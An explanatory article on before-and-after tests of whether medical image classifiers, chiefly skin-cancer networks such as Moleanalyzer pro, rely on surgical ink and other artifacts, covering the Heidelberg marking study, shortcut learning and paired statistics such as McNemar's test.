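# Before-and-after tests of whether a clinical AI relies on surgical markings or other image artifacts

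## Why a skin-cancer classifier might respond to ink beside the lesion

A before-and-after test checks what a medical image classifier responds to. Researchers give the classifier two images of the same case that differ in only one deliberate way, such as a line of ink on the skin, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the classifier relies on the ink. Ink is one kind of artifact, which is anything visible in a medical image that is not part of the patient's disease or anatomy. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, reported that a classifier approved for the European market labeled far more harmless moles as melanoma when the skin carried surgical ink.

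### Moles, melanoma and dermoscopy

A mole, or nevus (plural nevi), is a benign cluster of pigment cells. Most adults have between 10 and 40, according to the US National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*. Melanoma is a cancer that begins in the same cells. It is far rarer than a mole and far more dangerous, because it can spread to the lungs, liver, bones or brain. Treatment is more likely to succeed the earlier a doctor finds and removes the cancer.

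Some harmless moles look like melanoma. About one American in ten has at least one dysplastic nevus, a mole that tends to be large, uneven in color and ragged at the edge. These features are also warning signs of melanoma, but a dysplastic nevus rarely becomes one. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only by cutting out tissue and examining it under a microscope. Because a patient may have 40 moles, they usually remove only those that have changed or look suspicious.

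Dermoscopy helps them choose. A dermatoscope is a handheld magnifier with its own light and often a camera. *One-Stop Shop*, an article on diagnosing and treating basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, gives its magnification as 10 to 200 times. The article explains that doctors often put alcohol, oil or gel between the lens and the skin to reduce the light scattered by the surface, so that deeper structures show. Skin-cancer classifiers usually work on the resulting photographs.

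### From photograph to diagnosis

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products, which gives a large result wherever the patch matches a certain pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer combines everything into one number, z, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a malignancy score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of cancer. A threshold then turns the score into a diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.5, a lesion that scores 0.6 is classified as melanoma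 and one that scores 0.4 as a nevus.

Training sets the model's weights. The model scores an image whose diagnosis is already on record, and a loss function measures the error. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of images.

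To see how researchers grade the result, take an invented test on 100 lesions, 20 of them melanomas.

| True diagnosis | Classifier output: melanoma | Classifier output: nevus |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Nevus (80) | 16 | 64 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of nevi that it clears, here 64 of 80, or 80%. The 16 flagged nevi are false positives, and in a clinic each might lead to a needless excision. Overall accuracy is 82%.

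All of these figures depend on the threshold. A lower one catches more melanomas but produces more false positives. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen nevus, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's lesions form 1,600 melanoma–nevus pairs; an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the melanoma scored higher in 1,520 of them. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it can hide a large problem. If ink raised every score without changing the order, the AUC would stay the same, but at a fixed threshold many nevi would become false positives.

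### Ink and the other artifacts

Clinicians ink skin so that they can find the right spot again. *CORESS Feedback*, a collection of cases from a confidential reporting system for surgery, describes a 56-year-old woman whose surgeon excised the wrong site. Nobody had marked the skin before she entered the operating theater, but staff had completed the checklist early to save time and recorded the site as marked. *Advantages of Mohs Surgery in the Treatment of NMSC*, an article on surgery for non-melanoma skin cancer, notes that patients often cannot say where a biopsy took place once the skin has healed, and recommends taking a photograph at the time of the biopsy.

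Doctors plausibly mark and photograph the same lesions, the ones they are worried about. If they mostly excise suspicious moles, and ink moles before excising them, then melanomas will carry ink more often than nevi do. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study that kept photographs with surgical markings in its data, mentions a similar theoretical risk, that doctors might outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. Counting how often melanomas and nevi are marked in a particular training set would show whether the pattern holds there.

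Ink is fairly rare in the best-known public data. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found it in 621 of the 25,331 images (about 2.5%) in ISIC 2019, a training collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The marks were red, blue, purple, green or black, and some ran across the lesion.

Other artifacts are much more common. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labeled seven kinds of artifact in 20,211 images from three public collections, 19,000 of them from ISIC 2019. Two automatic detectors proposed the labels, and a dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher reviewed the cases where the detectors disagreed. Any visible trace was enough for a positive label.

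| Artifact | What counts as present | Share of ISIC 2019 images |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | A single strand, even a fine or cut one | 56.8% |
| Gel bubbles | One bright round bubble with a distinct rim | 37.2% |
| Dark corners | A dark area touching the image border, an effect of the round lens | 32.7% |
| Ruler | Any part of the scale, down to one tick mark | 20.3% |
| Ink | Any visible trace of a marking | about 2.5%, from the count by Wegley and colleagues |

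The remaining two kinds are the gel border, a bright ring where the contact gel ends, and patches, the colored adhesive markers that some clinics stick beside a lesion. Hair is part of the patient, but it obscures the lesion, and the data sets count it as an artifact. The percentages are approximate. Wegley and colleagues, using a larger set of images and a different procedure, found rulers in 13.6% of ISIC 2019. The labels in DermArtifactDB also record only whether an artifact is present, so an image with one hair gets the same hair label as an image with many.

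The frequency of artifacts varies most between image collections. Dark corners appear in 92.0% of the images in PH2, a set of 200 from one Portuguese hospital, but in only 1.7% of those in Derm7pt, which comes from a teaching atlas. This difference can create a correlation between artifacts and melanoma in a second way, which doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion. If someone pools images from two sources and the one with more dark corners contributes most of the melanomas, dark corners will predict melanoma because they indicate the source.

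In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) annotated the same seven kinds of artifact by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the atlas, and found only modest correlations between any single artifact and malignancy. Buler, Buler and colleagues (2026) produced 57,630 artifact labels for another ISIC set in *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, and reported significant differences in artifact frequency between lesion classes. These findings are compatible because even a weak association can be statistically significant in a large data set. But modest correlations don't fully explain why earlier classifiers performed well above chance even when a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the image. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network may add up many weak cues or, as they think more likely, rely on subtle differences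 in equipment or procedure that no human annotator would notice.

### How a correlation becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature the model uses that predicted the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A model can learn one even when training works normally.

A hypothetical training set contains 200 melanomas and 800 nevi, with ink on 80 of the melanomas (40%) and 10 of the nevi (1.25%). The classifier's weights start out random, so ink has no consistent effect on the score at first. When an inked melanoma scores too low, training strengthens the response to the patterns in that image, including both the irregular border and the purple line, because the label applies to the whole image and nothing marks which pixels are lesion. Inked nevi have the opposite effect, but there are eight inked melanomas for each one, so the effects do not cancel. Ink is also easy to learn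 because it has high contrast and looks much the same from patient to patient, whereas melanomas vary and share many features with dysplastic nevi.

In the imagined training set, ink is 32 times as frequent among melanomas as among nevi (40% divided by 1.25%). If ink is unrelated to the lesion's appearance within each diagnosis, the score that minimizes the loss multiplies the odds of melanoma by 32 when ink is present. A lesion whose appearance alone warrants a score of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) would then score 0.78 with ink (odds of 32 to 9). Without ink it would score 0.06, because the absence of ink is weak evidence for a nevus. Ink would therefore move the same lesion across a 0.5 threshold, even though both scores are correct for the population of that training set.

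Real networks need not reach this optimum, and a weak correlation may have little effect on them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) varied the strength of such a correlation in several data sets. On handwritten digits, where stroke thickness predicted the digit group, methods for suppressing the shortcut brought no substantial gain until the correlation held in more than 85% of cases. At 98%, the best of them raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30 on test images with the correlation reversed.

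### Why ordinary test results do not settle the matter

Developers usually test a classifier on images held back from the same collection, which have the same correlation between ink and melanoma. Suppose the test set has the same make-up as the imagined training set. A lesion-only classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets 160 melanomas and 720 nevi right, or 880 out of 1,000. An ink-using classifier that treats unmarked lesions the same way but flags every marked one as melanoma gets 176 melanomas and 711 nevi right, or 887 in all, so the shortcut raises the test score. In a clinic with the same mix of patients, where a nurse inks every lesion before photographing it, the lesion-only classifier would still get 88% right. The ink-using classifier would flag every lesion as melanoma, so its specificity would be zero and its accuracy 20%.

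Bissoto and colleagues make the same point about real models, noting that an unbiased network may well do worse than a biased one on the same test set because the bias raises the score there. Müller and Berens measured a similar effect using planted shortcuts, which are links that researchers build into the training data so that they know what the model could exploit. In one experiment, they selected chest X-rays so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis (fluid around the lungs or none) in 95% of the training images. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.79 both on the data set's standard test images and on a test set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated. On a test set with the link reversed, the AUC fell to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The standard test images were not built to carry the 95% link, so this is not quite the situation in the invented example. Still, someone who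 had only the first two figures would have had no reason to suspect that the model depended on the patient's sex.

Marked lesions will score higher than unmarked ones even if the classifier ignores ink, so splitting the test results by ink can't show whether it relies on the markings. In the invented test set, the lesion-only classifier, which ignores ink, flags 65 of the 90 marked lesions (72%) and 175 of the 910 unmarked ones (19%), because most of the marked lesions are melanomas. Comparing only nevi with nevi has a similar problem. A doctor who inked a nevus probably did so because it looked bad, and a classifier that uses only the lesion will also score a bad-looking nevus higher. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where the reason for an intervention gets mixed up with its effect. Matching patients by age or body site only partly helps, because the records don't include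 everything the doctor saw.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by photographing a mole, drawing beside it in ink, and photographing it again. The mole's border, colors and diagnosis stay the same, and the experimenter adds the ink whether or not the mole looks dangerous. A classifier that uses only the lesion should give both pictures the same score, apart from the effect of small differences between any two photographs. For the mole in the example above, the score from a classifier that had fully learned the ink correlation would rise from 0.06 to 0.78.

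## The Heidelberg study: the same moles photographed before and after marking

Dermatologists at Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany ran this experiment between August and November 2018. They had noticed during patients' regular checks that the hospital's classifier sometimes called a mole malignant although it had not changed since the last visit, and that the photographs in those cases showed surgical ink. Melanomas usually change over months, so a new malignant result for a stable mole suggested a problem with the photograph. This was weak evidence, because photographs from two visits can also differ in lighting, focus and how firmly the doctor pressed the lens against the skin. Winkler and colleagues therefore added the ink on purpose and described the results in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*.

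The classifier was Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial product from the German company FotoFinder. Its convolutional network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images with recorded diagnoses. The researchers used a malignancy score of 0.5 as the threshold for melanoma.

### 130 lesions, three images of each

The study covered 107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas. Each lesion appeared in three sets of images, but the researchers produced the marked images differently for nevi and melanomas.

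| Image set | 107 nevi | 23 melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Photograph of the patient's skin before inking | Photograph from an archive |
| Marked | Second photograph, after a doctor drew on the skin with gentian violet | The same archive photograph, with ink added in Photoshop |
| Cropped | Image cut down by hand to the lesion, leaving out the ink | Image cut down by hand to the lesion, leaving out the ink |

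Gentian violet is the purple dye in many surgical skin markers. Only the nevi received in vivo marking, meaning ink drawn on the patient's skin between two photographs. The melanomas received a superimposed artifact, which software pastes or draws onto an existing image, because the lesion has usually been removed by the time its picture enters an archive with a confirmed diagnosis.

The nevus half of the study was an experiment in the ordinary sense, because the researchers inked all 107 nevi regardless of how each one looked. The abstract understates this by calling the work a cross-sectional analysis and describing an "association" between markings and performance.

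### What the ink did to the scores

The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages. The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far off a result could plausibly be given the limited number of lesions.

| Measure | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean malignancy score of the nevi | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Nevi classified as melanoma | 17 of 107 | 58 of 107 | 3 of 107 |
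| Specificity | 84.1% (76.0–89.8%) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2%) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0%) |
| Melanomas classified as melanoma | 22 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% (79–99.2%) | 100% (85.7–100%) | 100% (85.7–100%) |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The main result is that specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. With ink on the skin, the classifier flagged more than half of the harmless moles. At least 41 nevi must have changed class, meaning their scores crossed the threshold between the two photographs, and the number is higher if any went from flagged to unflagged. The classifier raised 17 false alarms and found 22 melanomas in the unmarked set, compared with 58 false alarms and 23 melanomas in the marked set. False alarms per melanoma found therefore rose from about 0.8 to about 2.5. This ratio would be far higher in an ordinary clinic, where melanomas make up much less of the moles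 photographed than the 18% in this study.

This result depends entirely on the in vivo part of the study, because specificity is calculated only from nevi. The sensitivity and AUC figures are weaker evidence about real ink, since both involve the melanomas that the researchers marked in Photoshop.

Sensitivity had little room to rise, because the classifier had already caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink. The increase from 95.7% to 100% comes from one lesion, so it does not show that marking helps, and it is not good evidence that ink raises melanoma scores.

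The AUC fell much less than the specificity did. With every lesion inked, the melanoma still had the higher score in about 2,269 of the 2,461 melanoma–nevus pairs, compared with about 2,385 without ink. Specificity fell more because the threshold stayed fixed. A clinic that inked every lesion could recover some specificity by raising the threshold, but if it also photographed unmarked lesions, the higher threshold might miss melanomas among them.

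### Why some nevi hardly moved

The mean nevus score rose by 0.38, but this average describes individual moles poorly, because many scored almost the same after marking while others scored much higher. In a hypothetical example, if 58 marked nevi averaged 0.9 and the other 49 averaged 0.1, the overall mean would be 0.53, close to the real mean, even if no mole scored near 0.53.

The network may have responded to ink only in some pictures, perhaps depending on the position, shape or darkness of the line. Or it may have responded to ink in every picture, but with an effect too small to notice in nevi with very low scores. The same multiplication of the odds changes a score much less when the score starts near 0 or 1. Suppose ink multiplied the odds of melanoma by 50 for every mole. A nevus with an unmarked score of 0.05 would rise to about 0.72 and become a false positive. One that started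 at 0.001 would rise only to about 0.05 and would seem almost unchanged in the results.

The heat maps support the first explanation, though not decisively. A heat map colors an image by how strongly each part affects the score. The Heidelberg group used the simplest kind, which is made by working backward through the network to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. Pixels with a large effect appear bright.

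The ink stood out on the maps of nevi whose scores rose after marking, but not on the maps of nevi whose scores stayed about the same. Winkler and colleagues concluded that the blue markings were associated with the extra false positives. The maps add some detail about where in the picture the network was sensitive, but the case for reliance doesn't depend on them, because the researchers had already changed the ink and seen the score change. A map calculated from one marked photograph describes sensitivity to very small changes in its pixels, and removing a whole purple line is a large change.

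### Does Photoshop ink work like real ink?

Because the melanomas had only digital ink, the researchers compared three versions of each of 20 nevi to check whether digital ink had the same effect as real ink.

| Version of the 20 nevi | Mean malignancy score |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.15 |
| Gentian violet on the skin | 0.52 |
| Ink added in Photoshop | 0.59 |

The difference between real and digital ink was not statistically significant (P = .78). This P value means that if there were really no difference, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still appear in 78% of such studies. It doesn't mean there is a 78% chance that the two kinds of ink are equivalent. The data are quite compatible with no difference, but also with a difference large enough to matter.

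How large the true gap between the digital-ink and real-ink scores could be depends on how much the gap varied across nevi. As an illustration, its standard deviation (a measure of spread) might be 0.4, which is plausible if some scores change sharply and others barely change. With 20 nevi, the standard error (the uncertainty in the average gap) would be 0.4 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.09. The observed gap was 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.26. Digital ink might then have a somewhat weaker effect than real ink, or it might raise the score more than real ink does, by as much as a quarter of the whole scale.

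To show that two things are equivalent, researchers must choose in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, then show that the plausible range of the difference lies within that margin. Even if the two kinds of ink were identical, a study with a margin of 0.1 and the same assumed spread would need about 140 nevi, more than the whole Heidelberg study contained, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

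In this check, real and digital ink each raised the mean score of the same 20 moles by more than 0.35. That is decent support for using digital ink as a rough substitute when nobody can draw on the lesion, but it is not enough to assume that a digitally marked picture would get the same score with real ink. The check also involved only nevi, whereas the main study used digital ink only on melanomas.

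### The cropped images were too good

For the third set of images, the researchers cropped each marked photograph to the lesion, which removed the ink, and false positives fell from 58 to 3. Cropping seems to have done more than remove the ink, because that alone should have left around 17 false positives, as in the unmarked photographs. The mean nevus score was also lower after cropping, at 0.03 compared with 0.16 in the unmarked photographs.

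Something other than ink must therefore account for part of the improvement. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin, along with any hair, bubbles, scale marks or dark corners in it. It enlarges the lesion in the network's input too, because software resizes every picture to the same dimensions. If a mole is 500 pixels wide in a picture 1,000 pixels wide, and the network accepts pictures 300 pixels wide, the mole reaches the network at 150 pixels. If the picture is first cropped to 600 pixels, the mole arrives at 250 pixels, with much more visible detail. The Heidelberg results can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of scale.

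This matters for anyone who has only marked photographs and wants to measure the ink's effect. Someone comparing the marked images with the cropped ones would attribute 55 false positives to the ink, but the net increase from unmarked to marked images was 41. The other 14 nevi were false positives even without ink, and cropping happened to correct them.

### Limits, interests and advice

The researchers warned that most of their images came from fair-skinned patients in Germany, so the results might not hold for people with other skin types. Purple ink contrasts less with dark skin, and it's hard to predict whether that would weaken the effect or just change it. The study also included few melanomas, marked them digitally, and tested only one classifier. Another company's network might have learned from images with fewer markings, or none.

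The design also lacked two comparisons. The study did not include a second unmarked photograph of each nevus, which would have shown how much the score varies when nobody touches the skin. Ordinary variation is very unlikely to have pushed 41 more nevi over the threshold than under it, but the study can't show how much it contributed. The study also had no control mark, such as a line in a color or shape absent from the training images. Without one, it isn't certain that the network had learned to connect surgical ink with melanoma, because it might have reacted the same way to any strange object beside a mole. Winkler and colleagues suggested that markings may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images.

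Holger Haenssle, the senior author, disclosed honoraria or travel expenses from several companies that develop devices for skin-cancer screening, including FotoFinder. The study reported that the product's specificity almost halved after the moles were marked, so its result does not fit the usual concern that financial ties will bias a study in a product's favor.

The researchers advised avoiding skin markings in dermoscopic images that a convolutional network will analyze. In a clinic, this mostly means photographing the mole before marking the skin. They did not make cropping their main remedy, even though the cropped images gave the best results.

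All of these numbers come from the version the hospital used in 2018. By 2022, *Regulatory information*, a page from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for England's health service, listed Moleanalyzer pro at version 3.4. A newer version may have learned from different images or handle ink differently, so the 45.8% specificity on marked skin can't be assumed to apply to the current product. FotoFinder now offers a heat map beside the score and tells users on its product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, that it can help them see whether artifacts influenced the result. The heat map comes only with the online version, and the doctor still has to notice the problem, one picture at a time. Repeating the 2018 experiment would tell us much more about how often the problem still occurs.

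Nobody appears to have published such a repeat on a product version from 2025 or 2026.

### A recent product study with marked and unmarked lesions

*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (Mijares, Jairath and colleagues, 2025) reported results for lesions with and without pen marks, but the marked and unmarked lesions were different ones. The study tested DermFlow, a commercial system that uses a patient's history and a photograph to list possible diagnoses. It compared DermFlow with Claude Sonnet 4, the general-purpose model on which DermFlow is built, and with the diagnoses clinicians had recorded before surgery. Claude received only the photographs. All 68 lesions were suspicious enough for a biopsy, and 49 were melanomas. In 39 of the photographs, a clinician had already marked the site, for instance with a surgical pen.

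The table gives the share of lesions that each correctly classified as benign, atypical or malignant. "Any diagnosis" means the correct category appeared somewhere on the list.

| | First diagnosis, marked | First diagnosis, unmarked | Any diagnosis, marked | Any diagnosis, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermFlow | 53.8% | 37.9% | 97.4% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.8% | 3.4% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
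| Clinicians | 38.5% | 37.9% | 76.9% | 65.5% |

DermFlow did better on the marked lesions by both measures. It might have used the pen marks as a clue, but the marked lesions may simply have been easier, since clinicians also did better on them. The clinicians' lists contained the right category 11.4 percentage points more often for marked lesions, compared with 11.2 points for DermFlow. As Mijares and colleagues point out, clinicians usually make their diagnosis before anyone marks the skin, so the ink shouldn't have helped them.

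The first diagnoses look different, since DermFlow gained 15.9 points on marked lesions and the clinicians gained less than one. But the subgroups are small, so the researchers ran no significance tests on them. Three more correct answers on the unmarked lesions would have reduced DermFlow's gap to less than 6 points.

Accuracy is also an awkward measure of reliance here because a shortcut can raise it, especially when 72% of the lesions are melanomas. The harm would appear in marked benign lesions, and the study had only four benign lesions.

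A clinic could make this kind of study a before-and-after test by taking one extra photograph just before the clinician marks the site. The biopsy would later provide the diagnosis. Some of the lesions would turn out to be melanomas with real ink on the skin, which would fill the largest gap in the Heidelberg data.

### Stickers on skin and on cameras

Other dermatology studies have used physical before-and-after designs, but those most similar to the Heidelberg study had other purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence Smartphone Application for Detection of Simulated Skin Changes*, Lladó Grove, Reedtz and colleagues (2024) photographed the backs and legs of 24 healthy volunteers before and after sticking eight adhesive spots on each person. The spots were 3 millimeters wide and were black, brown or red. An app compared the two pictures and circled anything that looked new. It found 172 of the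 187 analyzable spots, or 92%.

The spots stood in for new moles, and the app was supposed to respond to them, so the result doesn't show whether it relies on artifacts. The false alarms are more relevant. The app circled 281 places where nobody had stuck anything, which is more than the number of spots it found. This happened even though one person took all the pictures with one phone under a fixed light, and the software first aligned the images and corrected their colors. Two photographs of the same untouched skin can evidently differ enough to mislead software, and an ink study has to allow for that. The spots would be a good tool for such a study because every patient could receive an identical artifact in a chosen color, whereas pen lines vary.

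In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, researchers put transparent stickers on the phone's camera instead of marking the skin. The stickers changed the apps' predictions in 50 to 80% of attempts. The researchers had optimized them to cause errors, so the result concerns deliberate attacks, not the ink or rulers that appear in ordinary photographs.

### Pen on glass, lead letters and calipers

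Outside dermatology, a physical test is easiest in pathology. Pathologists often draw on the glass of a microscope slide to point out a suspicious area, and a scanner copies the pen marks into the digital image. A technician can scan the slide, wipe off the pen and scan it again without involving a patient. Such pairs of scans exist for breast-cancer slides, but researchers used them to test software that erases ink, not to test whether a cancer classifier relies on the ink.

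Other studies clean the slides and keep no "before" image. For *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, which tested a product certified for use in Europe, staff removed all pen marks before scanning. This is sensible if the aim is to measure how well the product recognizes cancer. But the published accuracy applies to clean slides, so a laboratory that scans slides with pen on them can't tell from the study how accurate the product will be.

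One pathology study recorded a model's output before and after a physical change, though the model judged image quality, not disease. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*, PathProfiler flagged 26 of 574 prostate biopsy slides as poor quality. Staff cleaned and rescanned the 26, and the program's usability score improved for 19 of them. Staff also replaced the cover glass on some slides before a second rescan, after which every score was at least 0.5.

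The improvement may not be due to cleaning, because the staff also rescanned the slides. The original problem was nearly always poor focus, and each new scan is a new attempt at focusing. Selection may have helped as well. Slides picked for their low scores tend to score higher the second time even without cleaning, because some of the low scores were partly bad luck. This effect is called regression to the mean. The Heidelberg design avoids it because the researchers did not select nevi for low classifier scores. A pathology version could avoid it by rescanning a second group of flagged slides without cleaning them.

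A physical before-and-after test is harder with X-rays. Radiographers place a small lead letter in the picture to mark the side of the body as left or right, and sometimes add their initials. Taking a second X-ray without the letter would expose the patient to more radiation for no medical benefit. Paul Yi and colleagues instead covered the labels with black boxes in the image files. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), this raised a model's AUC from 0.844 to 0.857 in distinguishing normal from abnormal limb X-rays. Researchers could run a physical test without patients by X-raying bones or a plastic model of a limb with and without the letter, but no published study appears to have done so.

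In ultrasound, the artifacts are calipers, the small crosses and dotted lines an operator places on the screen to measure a lump. *Automated Removal of Caliper Annotations from Thyroid Ultrasound Images* warns that calipers can bias AI models and describes a network trained to erase them and fill in the tissue underneath. Testing their effect requires no physical intervention, because the machine draws them over a frozen picture. An operator can save that picture once before adding them and once after. The two versions would match exactly outside the calipers, unlike two photographs of a mole.

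## Measuring the change: paired statistics and repeat photographs

A before-and-after test produces two malignancy scores for each lesion. The effect of the artifact on lesion i is the difference between them:

dᵢ = sᵢ(with artifact) − sᵢ(without artifact)

If a nevus scores 0.06 without ink and 0.78 with it, the effect dᵢ is 0.72. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) calls the average of dᵢ over many images the causal concept effect. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a study of models that rate restaurant reviews, starts from the difference for a single case.

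The effect is causal because the experimenter adds or removes the artifact and changes nothing else. An artifact that correlates with the label in the training data may have no such effect. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, recoloring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the effect of color was zero. Comparing the network's average output for red bars and green bars would still have shown a large difference, because most of the red bars were horizontal.

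### Both outcomes for the same mole

Doctors can't normally observe an effect like this in a patient, because someone who takes a drug can't also go without it over the same months. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, citing the statistician Paul Holland. A drug trial compares groups of patients instead, which gives an average effect but not the effect on any one person.

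A convolutional network is easier to study because its weights stay the same once training ends, and scoring one picture doesn't affect the score of the next. Running the network on both pictures of a mole therefore gives both outcomes.

It is hard to get a second picture that differs from the first only in the ink. Software can add ink without changing any other pixel, but this only imitates real ink. With in vivo marking, dᵢ combines the effects of the ink and anything else that differed between the two photographs, such as the focus.

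Ink markings also vary. Feder and colleagues discuss the consistency assumption, which fails when a treatment has unrecorded versions with different effects. A thin violet line well away from the mole and a thick one across its edge are different versions of ink. In theory, Abraham and colleagues average over all the forms the changed case could have taken, but in practice they use one edited example. A doctor who draws one line beside each mole does much the same. Recording the color, width and position of each line would at least show whether the effect depends on them.

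### One set of scores, several summaries

Four invented nevi show how the usual summaries of a test can disagree. The threshold is 0.5.

| Nevus | Score without ink | Score with ink | Change | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.60 | Becomes a false positive |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Stops being a false positive |
| C | 0.02 | 0.12 | +0.10 | Stays correct |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Stays correct |

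The mean change is 0.10. The mean absolute change, which ignores the plus and minus signs, is 0.25. Specificity is 75% both with and without ink, although the classifier classified about half of the moles differently when ink was present.

Random variation between photographs raises some scores and lowers others, so it tends to cancel out of the mean change. It doesn't cancel out of the mean absolute change, which will be above zero even for two photographs of the same unmarked skin. The mean change is therefore better for detecting a consistent shift in one direction, and the mean absolute change is better for describing how far a typical score moves. If ink raised half the scores and lowered the other half by similar amounts, only the mean absolute change would show the effect, and only when compared with its value for repeat photographs of unmarked skin.

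Changes in predicted class need to be counted separately for each direction. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) notes that an overall rate of changed diagnoses mixes harmful changes with lucky corrections, so it also reports the share of initially correct diagnoses that became wrong or "unsure".

The published Heidelberg figures determine some of these quantities and only set bounds on others. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the mean change was 0.38, the rise in the nevi's mean score. The mean absolute change must be at least 0.38. Working out how many nevi changed class in each direction takes a little more arithmetic.

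### McNemar's test on the Heidelberg nevi

The classifier correctly cleared 90 of the 107 nevi before marking and 49 after it. Let b be the number it cleared without ink but flagged with ink, and c the number it flagged without ink but cleared with ink.

| | Cleared with ink | Flagged with ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared without ink | 90 − b | b | 90 |
| Flagged without ink | c | 17 − c | 17 |
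| Total | 49 | 58 | 107 |

The totals give b − c = 41, the net increase in false positives, but not b or c separately. If no nevus went from flagged to cleared, then c = 0 and b = 41. If all 17 original false positives were cleared, then c = 17 and b = 58. Between 41 and 75 nevi therefore changed class. After marking, the classifier misclassified between 46% and 64% of the 90 nevi it had originally got right.

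McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such changes lean in one direction. It uses only b and c. A nevus that the classifier clears both times adds one correct answer to each side of the comparison, and a nevus that it flags both times adds one error to each side, so neither affects the difference. If ink made no difference and the two photographs were otherwise interchangeable, each class change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how surprising the actual split would be:

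χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 correspond to P < .05. The formula gives the following results for the two extremes, with approximate 95% confidence intervals for the loss of specificity.

| Split | Class changes | χ² | Loss of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 41, c = 0 | 41 | 41.0 | 38 points (29 to 48) |
| b = 58, c = 17 | 75 | 22.4 | 38 points (24 to 52) |

In the first case, the exact P value is the chance that 41 coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)^41, or about 9 in 10^13. In the second case, P is about 2 in a million, though that split is hard to believe because the ink would have had to correct every existing false alarm while creating 58 new ones. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* gives P < .001 for the drop in specificity, which holds for every split compatible with its totals.

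For the melanomas, b = 1 and c = 0. With only one discordant pair, either direction of change is equally extreme, so the exact two-sided P value is 1.

### Which version of the test to use

With changes as lopsided as Heidelberg's, every version of McNemar's test gives the same answer. In a small study, the choice of version can determine whether a result counts as significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates this with 21 children who had their airways tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed over-reactive airways, and one child who had them before the transplant no longer did afterward. The χ² formula gives P = .034. The exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of a split at least this uneven and gives P = .070.

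Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided P value. For the children, the chance that exactly one of the eight changes goes in the minority direction is 8/256, or .031, so the mid-p value is .070 − .031 = .039.

They calculated how often each version would give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and between 10 and 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do so at most 5% of the time. The exact test never exceeded 3.7%, and is so cautious that it misses real effects. The χ² version sometimes exceeded 5%, reaching 5.4% at most, but the mid-p test never did. The mid-p test is a sensible default for an ink study with few class changes. The smallest result that can reach P < .05 with it is five nevi changing class, all in the same direction.

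### What an unpaired test throws away

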